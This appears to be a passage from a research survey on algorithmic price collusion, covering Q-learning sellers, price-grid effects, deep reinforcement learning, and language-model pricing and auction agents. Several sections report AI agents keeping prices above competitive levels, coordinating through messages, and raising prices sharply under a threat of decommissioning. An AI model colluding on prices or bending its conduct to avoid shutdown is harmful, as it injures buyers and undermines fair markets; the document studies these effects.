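John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning sellers charged well above cost even when they had no memory or cared only about the current round. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that such prices are "spurious" collusion, meaning that the sellers overlook a chance to earn more even though no threat deters them from taking it. They attributed these prices to the way the sellers explore.

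Asker and colleagues used optimistic initialisation, which sets every Q-value far too high at the start. Whenever a seller tries a price, that price's Q-value falls, so the seller switches to one it hasn't tried. The seller therefore explores without any random moves, but it stops exploring once its estimates have fallen to the profits it actually earns. The sellers in the 2020 experiment explored at random.

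The 2023 paper compares the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who pay up to 2. With optimistic initialisation, sellers without memory ended at high prices. With random exploration, they nearly always ended at about 1.07, the lowest of the 15 grid prices above cost. The random explorers ended almost exactly at cost when they had 100 prices to choose from. This is a clean test of the grid's effect, because a seller without memory still has only 100 Q-values to learn. The small margin on the coarser grid therefore came from the price step.

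In this market, patient sellers that had memory and explored at random earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit, and they responded to forced price cuts with price wars. Sellers that charged high prices because of optimistic initialisation did not respond to forced cuts in this way.

This supports the second premise for one market and one training method, but the premise doesn't hold everywhere. Memoryless sellers kept prices high when they always repriced at the same moment (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos), and memoryless bidders in first-price auctions ended far below the competitive bid (Banchio and Skrzypacz).

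Making sellers forgetful or impatient affects how they learn as well as their ability to retaliate. Taking away a seller's memory shrinks its table from 3,375 Q-values to 15, so each one gets 225 times as much experience. Making a seller less patient lowers its discount factor, which affects how much weight a new profit has relative to the old estimate. In Calvano and colleagues' data, the profit index fell to 0.16 as the discount factor dropped to 0.35, but rose slightly as it dropped further. They attribute the rise to this change in weighting. Competitive prices among forgetful or impatient sellers could therefore reflect easier learning as well as the absence of threats.

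### Price wars after a price rise

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the price war almost exactly. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 98 percent of pairs, both sellers returned to their earlier prices, after about five rounds on average.

They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival reacted much as it had to a cut, dropping its price from about 1.78 to 1.51 before prices recovered. A cartel has no obvious reason to punish a rise, since a rise takes no customers from the rival. Epivent and Lambin, who had found the same pattern earlier, also shifted the price grid below the Nash price. Sellers on that grid started price wars after price rises towards the Nash price.

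Calvano and colleagues (2023) note that, in theory, a collusive scheme can punish any departure from the agreed price, including a rise, but they find it puzzling that sellers learn such a rule by trial and error. The price wars after rises therefore don't rule out collusion, but they weaken the third premise, because a response that is the same for cuts and rises may have nothing to do with discouraging cuts.

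The recovery has a simpler explanation. Once learning stops, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle or cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers (89 percent), every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices in those pairs would have returned after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar figure, 92 percent of sessions, but took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

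Some of this stability would exist without any training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and disturbed their prices in the same way. Prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained sellers. The return took 14 rounds on average for the random pairs and five for the trained pairs. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and usually leads to a higher final price.

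Calvano and colleagues argue against this mechanical reading. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before recovering. They say a punishment would overshoot like this, but a stable system drifting back to its resting point would not. Their argument would be persuasive if the sellers' rules were smooth, but a lookup table can send prices anywhere on the way back, and the sellers also overshot after price rises.

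*Artificial Collusion* gives an example in which the forced cut is misleading. Two sellers can charge either the monopoly price or the Nash price, and both start at the monopoly price. They follow these rules:

| Last round | Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the high price | High | High |
| Only seller 1 charged the low price | Low | Low |
| Only seller 2 charged the low price | High | High |
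| Both charged the low price | High | High |

If someone forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. The cut costs seller 1 money as long as the discount factor is above about 0.27. The rules aren't an equilibrium, even though this looks like successful punishment. Seller 2 could charge the low price forever without any response from seller 1, and it would earn 9 percent more per round. Forcing a cut on seller 2 as well would reveal the problem. With 15 prices there are far more possible rules, so a few forced cuts can miss many such problems.

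With only two prices, one can also list every equilibrium. *Artificial Collusion* reports that by the end of its simulations of this small market, both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, but only about 43 percent of pairs had learned equilibrium strategies that punish price cuts. Many of the high prices must therefore have come from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium.

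### Deviations that pay

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on which deviation we test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the forced one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of their pairs, which agrees with the original result. On average, the seller gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 in later rounds, after discounting.

A seller could also exploit its rival in other ways, such as by cutting its price repeatedly and timing the cuts to the rival's responses. If the rival's table is frozen, finding the best plan is an optimisation problem with 225 situations, which a computer can solve exactly. The best plan increased discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 94 percent at most. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using a best plan, and in just one pair both sellers were.

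This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reports that about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that sellers gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure measures what a seller gains by changing a single price, in situations the sellers actually reach, and then returning to the learned rule. If so, both figures can be right, because a seller may need to make several changes, some in situations that never arise in normal play, to raise its profit.

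The 2020 paper's description fits this reading because it mentions solving a system of linear equations, which is how one would calculate the value of a fixed rule. The equations for a fully optimal plan are not linear, because they involve choosing the best price in every situation. Different training explains some, but not most, of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent.

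So the sellers' responses discourage a simple price cut but leave more sophisticated deviations profitable. Defenders of the collusion reading can reply that real firms don't compute perfect plans against their rivals either, and that a threat that deters the obvious deviation may be enough. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that retaliation may help stabilise prices against simple cuts. But they argue that a seller stays at the high price because it has stopped trying alternatives, and that it would switch if it had learned what those alternatives earn.

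They also found evidence against a learned preference for cooperation. They paired the frozen sellers with a scripted opponent that charges a high price until its rival undercuts it, then charges the Nash price forever. A seller that had learned to account for this threat would not undercut, but 77 percent of the trained sellers did so within four rounds. The researchers also wrote two punishment rules by hand in the same table format, and both worked, so the sellers' tables were large enough to hold such a rule.

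### Frozen sellers with new partners

A seller that had learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to collude with a seller trained in another session. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-matched their sellers at random with learning switched off. The price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, and 7 percent of the new pairs charged less than the Nash price.

The index was just as low, at 0.14, when the researchers matched sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so a difference in prices between new partners does not explain the result. The responses that lead a particular pair back to its usual price do not carry over to new pairs.

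Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had already found, with 20 prices, that frozen sellers return to roughly the Nash price on average when re-matched. They compare this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of a general pattern. In their experiments, collusion survived the change of partner if each seller could remember only its own last price. This is hard for either side of the debate to explain, because such a seller cannot see whether its rival has cut its price, yet its high prices are more likely to persist with a new partner.

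Calvano and colleagues ran a version of this test in which the sellers kept learning after the switch. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its original level. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, though that was still tens of thousands of rounds. Replacing one firm's pricing software in this market would therefore disrupt high prices only until the programs adapted to each other.

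### What the finer grid changes

The grid-refinement experiment of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso seems to test the set-up more directly. The price index fell as the grid became finer, but every pair trained for the same 2 million rounds, and a seller updates one Q-value per round. The table shows how few updates each Q-value received on average on the finer grids.

| Prices on the grid | Q-values per seller | Average updates per Q-value | Price index |
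|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

With 200 prices, at least three quarters of the Q-values never changed from their starting values. The researchers expected this to weaken coordination, which they explain as habits that pairs build up by repeatedly experiencing the same situations. The result supports that explanation.

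The sellers' starting values, rather than collusion, may explain why prices stayed above the Nash level even on the finest grid. According to *Artificial Collusion*, the best price against a rival that prices at random is about 1.58, which is 0.24 on the price index. A seller with the starting values of the 2020 experiment would choose this price before it had learned anything about its rival. The pairs with 100 and 200 prices ended at 0.24 and 0.23, with a standard deviation across pairs below 0.003. If these sellers had the same starting values, which seems likely in a replication, most of them probably ended close to where they began.

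The prices on the finest grid are therefore only weak evidence that collusion survives smaller price steps, and the fall in the index is only weak evidence that coarse steps caused the high prices. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices, which corresponds to a price index of about 0.49, twice the figure in the table. This suggests that differences in training account for a good part of the fall.

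It would take about 4.7 billion rounds to give the sellers with 200 prices as much experience per Q-value as the sellers with 15. A test that shifts the 15-price grid by half a step would need much less computation.

The range of the grid matters as well as its spacing. Most of the 15 prices lie between the Nash price and the monopoly price, so even two sellers who choose at random earn a profit index of about 0.50, based on the profits given in *Artificial Collusion*. If the 15 prices were spread evenly around the Nash price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than the Nash profit. The range therefore has a large effect on what the sellers earn early on, when they choose almost every price at random. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for more than 99.9% of the total discounted profit that each seller is supposed to maximise.

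The price range has less effect on the sellers' final profits. When Calvano and colleagues extended the price grid down to just below cost, the final profit index fell but remained above 0.60.

### Where on the grid sellers settle

An average index also does not show which prices the sellers choose. Timo Klein (2021) studied two Q-learning sellers who take turns changing their prices, so each responds to the other's last price. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make, and the seller with the lower price serves the whole market. At price p, buyers want 1 − p units in total. The sellers can choose from only seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and the monopoly price is 1/2. Klein found average profits well above the competitive benchmark.

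Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated this experiment 1,000 times and sorted the runs by their final prices. Both sellers settled at 1/3 in 42 percent of runs, at the monopoly price of 1/2 in 25 percent, and at 2/3 in 3 percent. The remaining 30 percent ended in Edgeworth cycles, in which the sellers undercut each other until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. The average profit of 0.109 per seller combines these very different outcomes.

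The size of the price step may explain why 1/3 was so common. The next table compares what a seller earns at each shared price with what it would earn in the same round by cutting its price one step.

| Shared price | Profit per seller | Profit after a one-step cut | Immediate gain | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.069 | 0 | none | 0% |
| 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.139 | 25% | 42% |
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 78% | 25% |
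| 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 125% | 3% |

Among the three higher prices, the sellers settled less often on those where undercutting was more profitable. If prices could take any value, a tiny cut from any of these three would almost double a seller's profit. But on this coarse grid, 1/3 is unusually safe from undercutting because the only lower prices are 1/6 and 0.

It also helps to explain Klein's finding that sellers cycle more on a finer grid. With 25 prices, a one-step cut from 1/3 raises immediate profit by 86 percent, compared with 25 percent on the coarser grid, and a cut from 1/2 raises it by 99 percent. These larger gains make fixed prices harder to maintain. Cycling doesn't necessarily mean competitive prices, though. In Siegieda's runs, sellers in a cycle earned an average of 0.094 per round, compared with 0.061 in the game's most competitive equilibrium.

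No pair stayed at 1/6 in the main experiment, even though undercutting from there would mean giving the product away. A patient seller can probably do better by raising its price and waiting for the other to follow. When Siegieda gave one seller no memory, so that it could not respond to such a move, 74 percent of pairs ended at 1/6. That price is an equilibrium of the one-round game on this grid, so sellers need no coordination to reach it, and the extra profit is the kind that a coarse tick creates by itself. Siegieda nevertheless counts the outcome as a form of coordination on a price slightly above the competitive level.

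Giving one seller a longer memory had the opposite effect. When one seller remembered two past prices and the other remembered one, 51 percent of pairs reached the monopoly price and only 5 percent cycled. All three versions used the same price grid, so the price step limits where sellers can settle but does not determine which of those prices they choose.

### Other algorithms and continuous prices

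Firms that use reinforcement learning today are unlikely to rely on a lookup table. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so one experience also changes the estimates for similar prices and situations. This makes fine price grids, and even continuous prices, much easier to handle.

Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared three algorithms in the 15-price market of Calvano and colleagues. Ordinary Q-learning reached a profit index of about 0.6. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network to estimate Q-values, reached about 0.1, which is no higher than the price grid alone can produce. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probability of choosing each price in small steps, ended near 0. All three used the same grid, so the grid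 is not enough to produce high prices.

The sellers in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) have no price grid. They use soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one neural network sets prices, another estimates what those prices will earn, and the seller keeps some randomness in its choices. Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers for 50,000 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning needs. The profit index ranged from about 0.1 to 0.6 and averaged about 0.3.

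High prices can therefore arise without price steps, but this result is less impressive than it looks. Two sellers who picked prices at random from the same range would earn more, about 0.4 by Frick's estimate and 0.5 by the figures in *Artificial Collusion*. The forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in only 36 percent of tests, compared with 41 percent after just 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. A seller already near the Nash price has little to gain from any one-round change, so an unprofitable cut is not good evidence of punishment.

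However, when the cut was profitable in Frick's tests, the gain was usually very small. The median change in profit across all tests was a gain of 0.003 percent. In the runs where the cut was not profitable, the rival retaliated for about one round, and prices then gradually recovered.

Some of these sellers also seem to respond differently to small and large price cuts. In a run that Frick presents as representative, prices recovered after a small cut but settled near the Nash level after a large one. That looks more like a punishment rule than the behaviour of most Q-learning pairs, which return to the same prices after any disturbance. Frick did not test whether sellers could gain by planning a full sequence of prices against a frozen rival, the test that most Q-learning sellers failed.

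The evidence on PPO conflicts. Frick reports that PPO sellers reach a profit index above 0.8 in about 5,000 rounds. Deng and colleagues found almost competitive prices with the same algorithm, but they limited it to 15 prices and trained it for 100,000 rounds. The price grid, the longer training or the many other settings that such algorithms require could explain the difference. Frick's sellers charge high prices whatever the rival does, so a rival could undercut them without retaliation, and longer training might teach them to undercut each other.

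PPO agents have learned something closer to punishment in a different kind of market. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) gave two traders 100 units each of the same asset to sell over ten periods. Every sale lowered the price for both traders. Together they would do best by selling equal amounts in every period, but each had a reason to sell early, before the other lowered the price. They could make sales of any size and see past prices, but not each other's trades. In all ten pairs, both traders ended with lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium.

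The researchers trained a new trader to exploit the average selling pattern, rather than choosing a deviation by hand. They then forced one of the original traders to copy the new trader's first sale. The other original trader responded by selling faster in periods two to five, which lowered the price while the first still had units to sell. In every pair, whichever trader deviated lost more from this response than it gained by deviating. The other trader could have responded in a way that was more profitable for itself and less harmful to the deviator, so the faster selling wasn't simply the best way to limit its own costs.

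This is stronger evidence of punishment than the price wars between Q-learning sellers, because a learning agent had found the deviation profitable. It also comes from a market without a price grid. But prices had almost no random movement, so each trader could infer the other's behaviour from any unexpected price, which would rarely be possible on a real exchange. The researchers also forced only the first sale before returning the trader to its learned strategy. A trader that planned all ten sales around the expected response might still gain by deviating.

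## Language-model agents that set prices and bid

A language-model seller can set a sensible price without first going through hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market. It reads a description of its task and a record of recent sales, then writes a price. It can usually choose any price in dollars and cents, whereas most Q-learning sellers choose from a short list. Unlike a Q-learning seller, it also has written instructions, and their wording affects its prices.

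Language-model agents can name any price, which makes them a useful check on the price-grid explanation. The standard two-seller market has a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. With one-cent price steps, it has no one-round equilibrium in which both sellers charge more than 1.48. If language-model sellers charge much more than that, extra equilibria created by the price step can't be the reason.

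### Two prompts for the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent's prompt included its unit cost and up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, along with its own sales and profits. The prompt left out the demand formula, and the agents couldn't communicate with each other. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote plans and insights that went into its next prompt. The researchers picked GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller.

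The experiments compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The "profit prompt" repeated that goal and warned against anything that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting prompt" encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or price wars.

Both prompts led to prices above the Nash level in 21 runs each. Agents with the undercutting prompt charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, or 0.48 on the price version of the collusion index. Agents with the profit prompt charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price. When the researchers asked, these agents confirmed in all 20 trials that lower prices sell more, so the undercutting prompt changed what the agents focused on without giving them new information.

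Models newer than GPT-4 can behave similarly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70. The profit index was only 0.43, although two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would score 0.89. The average price must therefore combine quite different outcomes, such as pairs that charged unequal prices or more than the monopoly price.

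Prompt wording also affected profits in first-price auctions, where Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Each agent earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction when told that lower bids bring higher profits, but 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often. One-cent bid steps can support equilibrium profits of about 0.5 percent at most, averaged over the three item values in the experiment, so the step could explain most of the 0.6 percent profit but almost none of the 11.5 percent profit.

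After each auction, the GPT-4 agents were told the lowest bid that would have won. The same information led Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders to bid competitively, because they used it to update their estimates for every possible bid. GPT-4 has no such update rule, and with the low-bid prompt it kept bidding well below the item's value.

### Talk of price wars and actual retaliation

To find out why the pricing agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, and most of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with one of these sentences, which raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. What the agents write affects their prices, but 0.039 is less than a fifth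 of the gap between the Nash price and the average price under the undercutting prompt.

Fish and colleagues also found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, especially with the profit prompt, and they read this as a sign of reward and punishment. But a seller that considers only the current round also lowers its price when its rival does, because its most profitable price has fallen. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), Tran and Yu calculate that such a seller matches 29 to 44 percent of a rival's cut. They also found the same statistical pattern in a language model told to consider only the current round.

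Tran and Yu tested for retaliation directly. They copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched only 37 percent of the cut. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the Nash level.

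They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, against different rivals. Before training, it charged about 7.40 for a product that cost 1. The table shows how the trained model behaved against a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Typical price | Response to a 10 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1.50 | almost none |
| A seller that copies its last price | 2.00 | none |
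| A seller that often undercuts it | 2.00 in the main run | matches the cut |

A model trained against a copying rival learns that its own price cuts hurt it because the rival copies them, but it never has to respond to a cut the rival makes first. When two such models compete, they keep prices high, at 2.00, even though either would profit from a cut. Two models trained against an undercutting rival also charge 2.00 and earn almost the same profit as the first pair, but they match each other's cuts. By the strict definition of collusion, only the pair that matches cuts is colluding.

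Even that collusion was weak. Seven of the nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced pairs with high prices, and a 10 percent price cut lost money in only four of those seven. Cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. The models never learned the price war that would have stopped the rival's undercutting. In each run, they tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely to learn that it would be profitable. Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

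### Sellers that differ from each other

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself, but real competitors may use different software, data and goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these one at a time using agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
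| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with less market data than the other | 7% |
| One agent and one Q-learning seller that keeps learning | 8% |
| One agent and one Q-learning seller that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or algorithm cut the price increase by more than half, but a difference in model size barely affected it. The larger model set a high price first, and the smaller one followed.

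High prices can survive with four sellers if the sellers use a different model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. The Nash price in these markets is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The next table covers markets where all four sellers used the same model, except for the opening prices, which come from every market the model took part in.

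| Model | Opening price | Average final price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | always 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | always 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 on average | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 on average | 2.62 | −0.15 |

The Claude sellers' prices ended 44 percent above the Nash price, four times the increase that Keppo and colleagues found with four sellers. The GPT sellers had a negative index because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost most of their customers, not because they competed.

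Mixing models didn't reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers scored 0.92, the highest of all, while markets with one seller of each model scored 0.02. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from stabilising in most markets. Prices stabilised in 11 of 100 markets that included GPT and in 102 of 120 that didn't.

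Retaliation seems to play little part in the high prices, which Lee calls collusion. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. DeepSeek sellers took advantage of this and earned more by charging 1.79 while their Gemini rivals charged 1.85. Like many Q-learning sellers, the Gemini and Claude sellers seem to have stopped adjusting while prices were still high.

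How a firm connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets where every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. Agents that read the full price history and named one price each round kept prices high. Agents that read a summary and assigned probabilities to a list of prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. Because the agents also differed in what they saw and how often they acted, the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing from a list rather than naming any price.

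### Buyers and sellers in double auctions

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five language-model sellers trade with five language-model buyers for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot per round, and each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer.

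| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 |
| Messages allowed | $90.52 |
| Messages allowed, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 |
| Messages allowed, with a threat from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages allowed, with both | $96.16 |

The threat was that management would decommission sellers that failed to keep healthy profit margins. It had a large and clear effect on prices, whereas the difference in prices with and without messages was within the margin of error.

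In the market Agrawal and colleagues studied, five sellers will sell at any price above $80 and five buyers will buy at any price below $100, so every price in between balances supply and demand. The paper nonetheless treats any price above $90 as higher than competitive. The prices in the table show how the two sides divided the $20 gain on each lot, not whether sellers pushed the price above a competitive level. The sellers' written reasoning is better evidence of collusion, since it showed more attempts to coordinate when they could exchange messages. These attempts didn't raise their total profits, which were about $451 with messages and $613 without, though both figures are imprecise. At the average prices, those profits correspond to roughly 43 and 79 lots sold out of a possible 150.

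In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of the human traders. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had different private values, which made $2.00 the single competitive price and six the competitive number of trades. Each of the five rounds lasted up to 300 turns, and in each turn one randomly chosen trader could post a better quote or accept an existing one.

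By the last round, the prices of Smith's human traders typically differed from the competitive price by 3.5 percent, compared with 11.7 percent for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 28.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 traders completed only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round on average and missed a third or more of the possible gains. GPT-5.4 mini did best, with 91 percent of the gains by the last round.

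The GPT-5.4 traders missed so many trades because they moved one cent at a time. Across all three models, most improvements to a quote were exactly $0.01, the smallest step the price format suggests. The GPT-5.4 traders mostly continued in one-cent steps until the bid and the ask met. If a round opens with a bid of $1 and an ask of $3, closing the gap this way takes about 200 improvements, and the round may end before the quotes meet.

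One-cent steps also complicate the evidence for collusion. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a seller who lowers its ask by only $0.01 may be signalling that it wants to cooperate. Struski and colleagues caution against this reading, because their traders did the same without any sign of a cartel. A one-cent cut is also the cheapest way to offer the best price.

### Round prices, stated limits and single cents

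Language-model sellers tend to choose round prices. Every Gemini seller in Lee's 220 cases opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Tran and Yu's trained models settled at 1.50 or 2.00. In an example that Fish and colleagues print in full, both sellers priced in multiples of five cents for nine rounds, although other agents in the study later narrowed their prices to ranges such as $2.32 to $2.33. Unlike a Q-learning seller, a language model can recognise round numbers because it reads and writes prices as text.

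A round price can be very unprofitable for sellers. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned 0.034 per round, less than half the Nash profit. A single seller that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.49 in that round, about 14 times as much. The agents nevertheless described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Round numbers don't create high-price equilibria in the two-seller market either. If both sellers considered only multiples of five cents, the highest one-round equilibrium would be 1.50. Even with multiples of 50 cents, if both sellers charged 2.00, either could raise its profit from 0.33 to 0.39 by cutting its price to 1.50. Round prices may give agents an obvious place to stop, but a seller can still increase its profit by undercutting a high one.

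Price limits stated in a prompt can influence the prices agents set, even when agents don't settle at the limit. Fish and colleagues told their agents the most that any customer would pay, such as $4.51 when the monopoly price was about $1.92. The agents didn't settle at that maximum, and some wrote that prices near it earned very little. Lee's prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5 and gave the unit cost as 1. Claude's opening price of 2.50 is halfway between the limits, and Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the cost and the upper limit, so these models may have been picking a midpoint rather than a round number.

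In some mixed markets, Bichler and colleagues saw an agent repeatedly return to the highest allowed price, which led its rival to raise prices too. Other numbers in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Tran and Yu added a reference price, 12 of 19 trained models charged it instead of the price they had learned.

The smallest price increment matters most when agents try to beat a visible quote, as in double auctions. Agents also used it in Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, where a series of one-cent cuts brought prices close to the Nash level in half the runs.

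### An experiment on the price step

None of these studies varies the price step on its own, so its effect on language-model agents is untested. The closest evidence comes from rescaling prices, as if changing the currency. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, which made a cent up to ten times smaller relative to the price, but they pooled the results. Tran and Yu multiplied prices by ten for six open-weight models, testing one of them both with and without reasoning, and the price index changed in six of the seven cases. Their self-trained seller, which had learned to charge half a unit above cost, still did so when its cost rose from 1 to 10, charging 10.50 in a market where the Nash price was 14.73. Rescaling also changes which prices are round, so these results can't isolate the effect of the step.

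A direct test could use the two-seller market and require prices in steps of 1, 5 or 25 cents, with the step stated in the prompt. A language model has no table of values to fill in, so a finer grid wouldn't leave it undertrained. The highest one-round equilibrium price is 1.48 or 1.50 for each of the three steps, so any large change in prices would come from how the agents choose numbers.

Three further changes would help to identify the cause:

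- Shifting the five-cent grid by two cents would remove 1.50 and 2.00 but leave 1.52 and 2.02.
- Multiplying every amount of money, including the step, by 1.37 would leave the incentives unchanged but make different prices round.
- Raising only the stated upper limit would show whether agents choose a price by its position in the allowed range.

If runs varied as much as in Lee's all-Claude markets, 20 runs per version would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.17 in the profit index. Runs of the all-Gemini markets varied more, so the same precision would take about 80 runs per version. Forcing price cuts in copied markets, as Tran and Yu did, would show whether any change in prices came with a change in retaliation.

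To test whether agents use the extra equilibria that a coarse price step creates, researchers would need a market where those equilibria are far apart. The market-maker model of Cartea and colleagues is suitable because an offer of 2 is an equilibrium with a tick of 1 but not with a tick of 0.5.

It would also be useful to test the same three price steps in the double auction of Struski and colleagues. If traders always improve a quote by the smallest amount, closing a $2 gap would take about 200 improvements with one-cent steps, 40 with five-cent steps and 8 with 25-cent steps. Coarser steps should then produce more trades before the round ends. If the number of trades stayed the same, the small steps would not be what limits trading in these markets.

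## Thresholds at which a rule changes

A threshold is a single value at which a rule changes, such as an income at which a tax rate changes or a bid at which a regulator intervenes, whereas price steps occur across the whole range of prices.

Suppose a worker pays 10 percent tax on an income of up to $100. Under a notch, a worker who earns more than $100 pays 20 percent on the whole income. Under a kink, the worker pays 20 percent only on the part above $100. Each dollar earned also takes effort that the worker values at 85 cents. The table shows what the worker has left after subtracting tax and the value of the effort.

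| Income | Left under the notch | Left under the kink |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| $99 | $4.95 | $4.95 |
| $100 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $101 | −$5.05 | $4.95 |
| $110 | −$5.50 | $4.50 |

The best income is $100 under both rules, but the notch gives the worker a much stronger incentive to stop there. Earning a dollar more or less than $100 leaves the worker 5 cents worse off under the kink, while earning a dollar more leaves the worker $10.05 worse off under the notch. The kink makes $100 the best income only for workers whose effort costs between 80 and 90 cents per dollar earned. The notch deters even a worker whose effort costs nothing from earning slightly more than $100, because take-home pay drops from $90 to $80.80 at $101 and doesn't return to $90 until income reaches $112.50. Economists call the incomes between $100 and $112.50 dominated, since the worker could work less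 and take home more.

A kink where the rate falls has the opposite effect. If the tax is 20 percent up to $100 and 10 percent above it, the same worker loses 5 cents on each dollar below the threshold and gains 5 cents on each dollar above it. An income of $100 is now the worst choice, and the worker should earn either nothing or more than $200.

### Taxpayers at notches and kinks

Pakistan's income tax used to have many notches, because crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) found sharp clusters of taxpayers just below the bracket limits and fewer than expected just above them. The limits were round numbers, which people tend to report anyway, so the researchers subtracted the clustering at similar round numbers without a notch. A 2008 reform provided the boundary test in a real economy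 by removing the notches for wage earners, and the clusters disappeared. The reform also created new kinks, which produced no statistically significant clusters.

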